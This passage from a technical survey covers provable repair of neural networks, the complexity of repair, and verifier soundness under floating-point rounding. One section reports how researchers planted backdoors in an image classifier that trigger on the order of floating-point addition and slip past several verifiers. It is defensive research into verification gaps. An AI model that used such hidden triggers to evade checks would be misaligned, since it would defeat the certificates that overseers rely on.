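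The layers before the first edited one stay constant too. A standard tool such as DeepPoly or auto_LiRPA can therefore compute constant ranges for the activations that enter the first edited layer, and the size of the LP depends only on that layer and the ones after it. An LP that repairs 50 images together contains 50 sets of bound variables but only one set of weights. If a property allows several alternative output regions, PREPARED needs a mixed-integer program.

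PREPARED also loses precision because it applies the output limits to a separate range for each output. Suppose a classifier has one feature h in [1, 2] and the scores h + 0.5 and h. The first score is always higher, but the ranges [1.5, 2.5] and [1, 2] overlap, so the LP would lower the second score's weight by 0.25 even though the classifier is already correct. When only the last layer is editable, an LP could avoid this by bounding the difference between the scores directly, since that difference is still linear in the weights.

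### Where "exact" stops

Tao and Thakur prove that their upper bound for a ReLU layer and both bounds for an affine layer are exact. Each result applies to a single layer whose input ranges are given, and does not make the bounds on a whole network exact.

If every weight and bias stays at its original value, PREPARED's layer-by-layer bounds are no tighter than interval arithmetic. Its affine rule and smallest valid ReLU ceiling are then the same as in interval arithmetic, and its floor c·z̲ is never higher than interval arithmetic's max(z̲, 0). In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1, PREPARED gives at best [−1, 5], while the chords give an upper bound of 2 and the true maximum is 1. For an unstable neuron with range [l, u], PREPARED's ceiling is the constant u. The chord keeps the activation's dependence on its pre-activation z, so it reaches u only at z = u and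 is lower elsewhere in the range. This dependence also lets the x1 terms cancel. Tao and Thakur leave using their relaxation for verification to future work.

For editing, this looseness makes the changes larger. Write f with a third neuron as a1 + a2 − a3 + 1, where a3 = ReLU(x1 + 1). Each activation ranges over [0, 2]. Suppose f must be at most 1/2 and only the last layer may change. With weights w1, w2, w3 and bias b, PREPARED's upper bound on the output is

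2·max(w1, 0) + 2·max(w2, 0) + 2·max(w3, 0) + b.

This is 5 for the original values 1, 1, −1 and 1. The smallest change that brings it down to 1/2 is to set w1 = w2 = 0 and b = 1/2, which totals 2.5. The edited network computes −x1 − 1/2, so the edit has removed both neurons that made f nonlinear. Lowering b to 1/2 alone would have been enough, a total change of 0.5.

Tao and Thakur state that a solution of their LP solves the editing problem. The edit always satisfies the property, but this example shows that it may not be the smallest one that does.

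### Edits on the 2022 competition benchmarks

Earlier LP-based methods could not handle large input sets. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) introduced APRNN, which works from a list of the input set's corners. This is practical for single points and small polygons, but the box around a small colour photograph has 2^3072 corners.

Tao and Thakur therefore built baselines by combining older editing methods with a verifier. The editing method changes the network, and then a search looks for remaining counterexamples. If it finds none, the verifier checks the property. These steps repeat until the proof succeeds. One baseline used APRNN on the counterexamples, and the other used DL2, a training method that adds a penalty for violations to the loss. Both used α,β-CROWN as the verifier.

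The first experiment used 12 of the 15 benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition. Tao and Thakur left out two because their implementation did not support sigmoid, and a third because computing the ranges ran out of memory. In 423 cases a network violated a property, and each method had 600 seconds to repair that one violation. PREPARED succeeded in all 423 cases, DL2 in 185 and APRNN in 117. PREPARED needed at most 45 seconds and usually less than 10.

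These counts alone are weak evidence of useful repairs. A network that gives the same output for every input can satisfy any single property whose limits can be met, and an editor can produce such a network by setting the last layer's weights to zero. PREPARED looks for small changes, but the example above shows that its bounds can push it toward constant outputs. The competition supplies no test data for these networks, so Tao and Thakur could not measure how accurate the networks remained after repair.

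The second experiment is a harder test, because each network had to satisfy all of its properties together, and different input regions can require different outputs. PREPARED repaired 62 of 66 networks within an hour each, compared with 45 for DL2 and 48 for APRNN. Most of these networks came from the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system, where the three methods were close:

| Networks | Total | DL2 with verifier | APRNN with verifier | PREPARED |
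|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 42 | 38 | 40 | 42 |
| All others | 24 | 7 | 8 | 20 |

Three of PREPARED's four failures were on convolutional networks that predict the remaining life of a machine part.

### Images, sentences and a model of the Earth's mantle

The other experiments also measured accuracy. For images, Tao and Thakur took two classifiers that earlier researchers had trained with SABR, the certified training method that uses small boxes. Each had to classify 50 fog-covered images correctly throughout a box of radius 0.5/255 (CIFAR-10) or 1/255 (TinyImageNet). Neither network classified any of these images correctly before the edit. The baselines now included SABR and STAPS, a related certified training method. The column "similar images" counts correct labels on 200 versions of the same images with other amounts of fog:

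| Dataset and method | Repaired, of 50 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Similar images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, before editing | 0 | 79.2% | 75.8% | – | – |
| DL2 with verifier | 50 | 73.6% | 70.4% | 197 | 4,780 s |
| SABR with verifier | 50 | 57.1% | 52.7% | 200 | 38 s |
| STAPS with verifier | 50 | 57.4% | 54.3% | 197 | 15 s |
| APRNN | 5 | 79.0% | 75.1% | 113 | 20 s |
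| PREPARED | 50 | 75.3% | 71.5% | 189 | 88 s |
| TinyImageNet, before editing | 0 | 28.9% | 20.5% | – | – |
| DL2 with verifier | 47 | 22.8% | 15.1% | 190 | 14,400 s (limit) |
| SABR with verifier | 50 | 20.2% | 13.4% | 192 | 230 s |
| STAPS with verifier | 50 | 20.8% | 13.1% | 191 | 112 s |
| APRNN | 12 | 28.8% | 18.6% | 115 | 417 s |
| PREPARED | 50 | 28.2% | 16.8% | 149 | 663 s |

Among the methods that repaired all 50 images, PREPARED preserved the most accuracy on both datasets. It was slower than SABR and STAPS, and on TinyImageNet its repair carried over to far fewer similar images. The repair also lowered certified accuracy on the full test set by about four percentage points on each dataset.

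The third experiment used BERT, a transformer that here classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. The verifier was DeepT, which is incomplete, so the counts of robust sentences are lower limits:

| Method | Robust at ε = 0.0001, of 66 | Accuracy | Time | Robust at ε = 0.0005, of 26 | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 60 | 84.1% | – | 25 | 84.1% | – |
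| DL2 with verifier | 52 | 83.0% | 12,108 s | 23 | 79.7% | 5,610 s |
| APRNN | 61 | 83.5% | 6 s | 23 | 81.3% | 5 s |
| PREPARED | 66 | 83.5% | 981 s | 26 | 82.4% | 326 s |

PREPARED was the only method that made every sentence provably robust, but it had only six sentences to repair at the smaller radius and one or two at the larger. The count for the larger radius is uncertain because the paper's text gives 24 robust sentences before editing and its table gives 25.

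In the image and sentence experiments, PREPARED's final edit changed only the last layer. No ReLU follows that layer, so these experiments test the inequalities for variable weights but not the variable ceiling for ReLUs. The mantle experiment tests that ceiling because its final edit changed the last three layers.

In that experiment, a small convolutional network learned to predict a slow flow in the Earth's mantle from a numerical simulation. The flow has to conserve mass and must not cross the boundary of the region. Tao and Thakur first trained the network by ordinary gradient descent, then used PREPARED to enforce both conditions on the convex hull of all the training points. The errors below come from separate test data:

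| Method | Prediction error | Mass conservation error | Boundary error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation data | – | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | – |
| Gradient descent | 0.26% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.59 | 395 s |
| DL2 | 1.59% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.08 | 14,674 s |
| Gradient descent, then APRNN | 0.50% | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 570 s |
| Gradient descent, then PREPARED | 0.50% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 684 s |

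PREPARED reduced the mass conservation error to the level of the simulation. The boundary error remained about 100,000 times that of the simulation, although it was 200 times smaller than with APRNN. Enforcing the conditions nearly doubled the prediction error.

### Smaller edits from linear bounds and duality

If only the last layer changes, the earlier layers are constant and the chords of their neurons are valid again. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reduce the size of the edits. Its method, ProF, repairs classifiers that treat similar people differently, such as one whose credit decision changes when only the applicant's gender changes. For each person in a repair set, the classifier's output must have the same sign for everyone who differs from that person only in sensitive attributes, or in sensitive attributes and slightly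 in others.

ProF first uses gradient descent to narrow the ranges of the last layer's inputs over each group of similar people. This step alone guarantees nothing, so ProF then edits the last layer with a solver. A simple version of this second step uses the same product inequalities as PREPARED. Ma and colleagues found that this version changes the weights more than necessary because it accounts for combinations of activations that no input produces.

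Their improved version bounds each activation above and below by a linear function of the network's inputs. The activations and inputs then fill a polytope instead of a box. For a product with variable weights, checking the two ends of each range no longer works, because a polytope can have very many corners. ProF uses LP duality instead:

1. For any fixed last-layer weights, finding the lowest output over the polytope is an LP.
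2. In its dual, the solver chooses a non-negative multiplier for each of the polytope's constraints. Every permitted set of multipliers gives a sound lower bound on the output, and the best set gives the exact minimum over the polytope.
3. The dual contains no product of a weight and an activation. The weights appear only on one side of linear equations for the multipliers, so the solver can choose weights and multipliers together.

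The upper bound works the same way. A binary variable for each person records whether the whole group should have a non-negative or a negative output, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer program.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network much like the running example. Its hidden neurons have pre-activations x1 + 6·x2 and x1 − 6·x2, with x1 in [0, 8] and x2 in [−1, 1], and its output is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of their activations. The output has to be at least 0 everywhere. The table compares the smallest last-layer edits for this network and for the requirement that f be at most 1/2:

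| Set used for the last layer's inputs | Total change, f | Total change, fairness example |
|---|---|---|
| A separate range for each activation | 2.5 | 0.129 |
| Linear bounds in the network's inputs | 1.5 | 0.098 |
| Exactly the values the network produces | 0.5 | 0.075 |

For f, the linear bounds remove half of the unnecessary change. The edit keeps both nonlinear neurons because it only lowers the bias. Ma and colleagues prove that the edit with linear bounds is never larger than the edit with separate ranges.

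On four datasets, ProF removed on average 96% of the unfair decisions for the people in the full dataset and 93% across the whole input space, while the best earlier method removed 71% and 73%. The proof covers only people similar to those in the repair set, so these percentages measure how well the repairs generalised. The duality step, as ProF uses it, works only for the last layer, because if an earlier layer changed, the chords after it would again have to cover every possible edit.

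### Gradients and other properties

A year after PREPARED, *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) extended editing from a network's outputs to its gradients, which describe how strongly each input affects an output. Its method, ProGrad, requires every ReLU to keep its original on/off state at each chosen input. The gradient is then a product of weight matrices, with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero. Since only one of these matrices may change, the gradient is linear in the weights being edited.

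At the point (0.5, 0.2), for example, both neurons of f are on. If w1 and w2 are the weights from x1 to these neurons, the derivative of f with respect to x1 is w1 + w2 − 1, which is 1. To lower it to 0.8, ProGrad can reduce one weight by 0.2, as long as both pre-activations stay positive.

Tao and Thakur used ProGrad to correct explanations of a network's decisions. For 100 noisy photographs, they required the image classifier ResNet152 to base its decision on the same areas as for the clean versions. The edit raised the share of requirements met from 7% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 78.3% to 78.1%. For the language model Qwen3-1.7B, they set targets for how much each word in 100 sentences should influence its judgement of sentiment. The share of targets met rose from 27% to 100%, and accuracy rose from 85.9% to 88.2%. With ordinary fine-tuning, the share reached at most 32%. ProGrad's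 guarantee covers only the chosen inputs, and Tao and Thakur leave extending it to the boxes around them for future work.

Other repair methods also restrict the change to one layer. *WARP* (2026) edits the second-to-last layer of transformers that classify text. An activation function separates this layer from the scores, so WARP approximates the effect of a weight change as linear and solves a series of quadratic programs. It derives its guarantees from the resulting margins. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) repairs barrier certificates, which are functions that show that a controlled system stays out of unsafe states. When a new unsafe region appears, it edits the last layer of an existing certificate, because the required conditions are linear in that layer's weights.

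### How hard repair is in general

PREPARED runs in polynomial time because it replaces the repair problem with an LP, so it can miss edits that would repair the network. Freezing the later layers also rules out edits that change the weights of several layers. Wurm studies whether changing at most k parameters can make a property hold for every input, with no relaxation and no frozen layers. When k = 0, this is ordinary verification, so repair is at least as hard as verification.

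If the new parameters must come from a finite grid of values, repair is in the class Σ₂ᴾ, because a solver could guess the new values and then verify the property once. If the parameters can be any real numbers within linear limits, Wurm places repair in the class ∃∀ℝ, which covers statements of the form "there are real numbers such that, for all other real numbers, these polynomial conditions hold". Wurm conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in both classes but has not proved it.

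The polynomials arise because a variable weight multiplies an activation that already depends on other variable weights, so a chain of d layers can produce terms of degree d. Wurm studies a related question, whether small errors in the stored weights can make a network produce an unsafe output, and proves that even without ReLUs, answering it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. With constant weights, verifying the same network takes a single LP. Making the errors smaller does not remove the difficulty. The proof requires the network to use some weights in two places, as convolutional layers do, and the complexity without shared weights is unknown.

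Wurm also points out that repair tools usually search over real numbers and then round the result to values a computer can store. A proof for the unrounded weights does not automatically apply to the rounded ones.

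## Soundness under floating-point arithmetic

The proofs behind all these methods assume real numbers. Verifiers and deployed networks compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so most operations round their results. A verifier that ignores its own rounding may report a bound that is slightly too tight. Even if the verifier computes the bound exactly, rounding inside the deployed network may push the output past that bound.

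### How a sum depends on its order

Neural networks usually run in single precision (float32), which stores 24 significant binary digits. Between 2^24 and 2^25, float32 can represent only even whole numbers. 2^24 + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rounding rule rounds it to 2^24. Evaluated from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 therefore gives 0, while 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. Double precision (float64) gives 1 in both cases, but the same error occurs when 2^53 replaces 2^24.

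Suppose the last layer of the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1, also adds 2^24 and −2^24. In exact arithmetic these terms cancel, so the true range is still [0, 1]. At x1 = x2 = 0.75, the activations are 1.5 and 0, and the true output is 0.75. Now suppose a float32 program adds the activations, then 2^24, then −2^24. It rounds 2^24 + 1.5 up to 2^24 + 2, so the sum after adding −2^24 is 2. Subtracting x1 gives 1.25, which is above the exact upper bound of 1. If the program subtracts x1 before it adds 2^24, the output is 0.

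The order of operations depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the program processes at once. On parallel hardware, it can change from one run to the next.

### Why outward rounding is not enough

A verifier that uses outward rounding rounds the lower end of every range down and the upper end up, so each range contains the exact result despite the verifier's own rounding errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds enclose the real-number output, and practically sound if they enclose every output that the deployed network can produce. They prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding is theoretically sound. It is also practically sound if the deployed network always adds in one fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules.

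The verifier's bounds can exclude the program's actual output if the two add terms in different orders. Take the float32 sum 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24. If the verifier adds from left to right, every intermediate result is representable, so interval arithmetic returns exactly [2, 2]. A program that computes 2^24 + 1 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right loses both ones to rounding and returns 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier uses the program's order, outward rounding gives [0, 4], which contains both 0 and 2.

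DeepPoly and CROWN have the same weakness. When the inputs are constants, back-substitution only reproduces the sum, which the verifier then evaluates with interval arithmetic in its own order. To cover every order this way, it would need to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Szász and colleagues prove that adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the smallest result, and they suspect that the problem is NP-hard. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the verifier still bounds the real-number network.

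### Backdoors triggered by the order of addition

Szász and colleagues used such sums to build backdoors. They took a convolutional MNIST classifier from Wong and Kolter and added a neuron that sums constants. One result of the sum leaves the classifier unchanged, with 98.11% test accuracy, while another activates the backdoor and reduces accuracy to 0.11%.

They tried three order-sensitive triggers in eight settings, which combined two libraries (PyTorch and Flux), CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. A fourth trigger detects the precision. They then ran eight verification methods on the first 100 test images. In the table, ω is 2^24 in single precision and 2^53 in double precision:

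| Trigger | Sum inside the added neuron | Active in | Methods that detected the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | ω/4 four times, 1, −ω/4 four times, all repeated 15 times | 5 of 8 settings | 8 of 8 |
| Order 2 | 1/256 added 512 times, then ω, then −ω | 1 of 8 settings | 4 of 8 |
| Order 3 | 1 added 512 times, then ω, then −ω | 0 of 8 settings | 0 of 8 |
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | the targeted precision | 0 of 8 |

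Changing the batch size was enough to turn the first trigger on or off. In PyTorch on a GPU, it was active for single images and inactive for batches of ten.

MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN missed the second trigger. DeepPoly, DeepZ and two methods built on them detected it. Szász and colleagues attribute this to wider intervals and perhaps a lucky order of addition. The third trigger was never active in their settings, but they argue that a verifier should still detect it, because nobody can list every order of addition a complex system might use.

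These networks are deliberately malicious, so the results show what an attacker could hide, not how often ordinary networks' outputs fall outside the computed bounds. The results also don't cover PyRAT, the verifier that came third in the 2026 competition. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on CPUs but not on GPUs, and PyRAT's competition entry ran on a machine with a GPU.

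### False certificates from a verified program

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured the effect of rounding on ordinary networks too. The study covers certifiers that rely only on a Lipschitz constant, like the spectral-norm test in the SDP-CROWN experiments. They certify an image if the original label's score exceeds every other label's by more than L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the score difference and ε is the Euclidean radius. This test is usually conservative, so one might expect its slack to absorb rounding errors.

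Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions and has a formal correctness proof. Murray's search found false certificates for all three of the certifier's image classifiers, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found no false certificates.

The result changed when Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer, which leaves L unchanged. The large numbers nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, like the 2^24 terms in the running example, but in float32 they leave large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the attack found an image within the radius that the network labels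 differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

### Adding an error term to the bound

A larger L cannot fix this. However close two inputs are, rounding can still move their outputs apart by a fixed step, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant of the real-number network and requires

lead − L·ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

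E_centre bounds the rounding error in the lead at the original input, and E_ball bounds it at every other input within ε. Both terms are necessary because L applies to the real-number network, so the proof converts the floating-point lead to a real-number one at the original input, then converts back at the other input.

The error bound grows from layer to layer. If D is the largest possible rounding error in a layer's inputs, the error in its outputs is at most αD + β, where α is close to the spectral norm of the weight matrix and β covers the new rounding in that layer. For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most about n·2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values, in any order of addition. For 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24, this bound is about 8. The true value is 2, so the bound covers the result 0 that interval arithmetic missed. The certifier also checks that no number overflows.

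Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. It also certified nothing on the altered networks. The next table gives the cost on ordinary networks as the percentage of test images that are correctly classified and certified. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, in versions with 62 and 47 classes. GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly, charges for rounding inside its analysis:

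| Network | Lipschitz, real numbers | Lipschitz, float32 | Lipschitz, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, real numbers | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 90.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0 |

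For the "with measurements" column, Murray also ran each network in float64 and used the measured values to tighten the error terms. The comparison with GPUPoly is inexact because GPUPoly had to cover only a box inside the Euclidean ball.

The CIFAR-10 network lost 19 points, while the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, lost less than one. Rounding errors grow with the magnitude of the input vector, and the allowance L·ε grows with the radius. The input's magnitude is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and about 35 times the radius for EMNIST.

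GPUPoly loses more because it adds an allowance for rounding error to every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound with depth and width. Murray also tried a deliberately lenient version that undercounts float32 rounding. It retained 99.6% of GPUPoly's real-number result on MNIST, but only 1.3% to 70% on the other networks. The third order trigger shows that DeepPoly is not sound for every order of addition, although Murray counts it among the verifiers that are sound for floating-point execution.

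Both tools kept all their certificates in float64 but certified nothing in 16-bit precision. Murray's guarantee assumes standard rounding after every operation, so it doesn't yet cover fused operations or accelerators that mix precisions.

The certifier must also control rounding errors in its own arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues use exact fractions, but their method needs tens of hours to bound the spectral norm of the CIFAR-10 network's first layer. Murray uses float64 and tracks the errors, computing the bounds for the whole network in 19.5 seconds. Each image then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

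### Verifying a network's code

Software verifiers avoid the gap by analysing the program that will run, including its rounding and order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct answers were known in advance for most programs, and each run had a 15-minute limit.

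In one of their examples, rounding can make interval arithmetic unsound. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic, so its values at the ends of a range bound all the values between them. In float32, however, it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at the slightly larger input 15.0000029.

On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which the study's researchers help develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Of 331 problems taken from the neural network verification competition, CBMC solved 80 and the other verifiers solved none, although these networks have only 64 to 512 neurons.

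The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct and 10 wrong answers, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong.

While translating the competition problems into C, Manino and colleagues found that changing the implementation can also remove a violation. For 2 of 208 properties with published counterexamples, none of those counterexamples violated the property in the C version.

### Counterexample checks at the 2026 competition

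Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the input or output limits, as long as the violation was within a small tolerance. A true property could therefore appear false, and two tools with opposite answers could both be right. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. A counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted input set, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU.

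If the output in the reference run violates the property exactly, the tool that submitted the counterexample receives full points, and any tool that claimed to have proved the property receives a penalty. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the submitting tool still receives full points, but the other tools keep their points. The reference run also has rounding errors, so borderline verdicts apply only to the software and hardware used in that run.

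Eight of the 13 tools had incorrect results in the regular track. The counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, and the report does not attribute them to rounding:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | A bug made its counterexamples invalid |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification |
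| SuperSimple | 14 | All on networks that encode logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts |
| SobolBox | 2 | Not stated |
| CORA | 1 | Networks that encode logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

A low count of incorrect results is weak evidence of soundness, because the organisers could detect a false proof only if another tool found a valid counterexample. SobolBox estimates output ranges from samples, and its developer states that its claims of proof are unsound. It still received credit for 204 proved properties and had only two incorrect results.

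To address this problem, the α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems, some with counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 and had one incorrect result, Vibecheck found 39 and had no incorrect results, and NeuralSAT found 13 and had eight incorrect results. The benchmark can expose any kind of verifier mistake, but it runs the networks in one reference environment, so it does not test other orders of addition.

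### Proofs that another program can check

In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require a machine-checkable proof whenever a tool claims that a property holds. A small checking program could then confirm the result, so users would no longer have to trust a large verifier running on a GPU.

A formal proof of soundness holds only for the model of the network it assumes. Tobler and colleagues' certifier was formally verified, but it issued false certificates because the proof assumed that the network computes in real arithmetic. Murray proved the floating-point theory in the proof assistant Rocq, taking a few standard facts about spectral norms as axioms. The certifier based on this theory is about 2,000 lines of Python and has no formal proof.

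PANDA, the system that proves CROWN bounds without revealing the weights, uses scaled integers because most zero-knowledge proof systems cannot handle real-number arithmetic, as Zhong and colleagues explain. Its proofs show that the bounds were calculated correctly in integer arithmetic, but they do not cover the rounding that occurs when a GPU runs the network. Running the network in integer or fixed-point arithmetic could narrow this gap. Integer sums do not depend on the order of addition unless they overflow, and Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point networks with bounded rounding error as a possible route to practical soundness.
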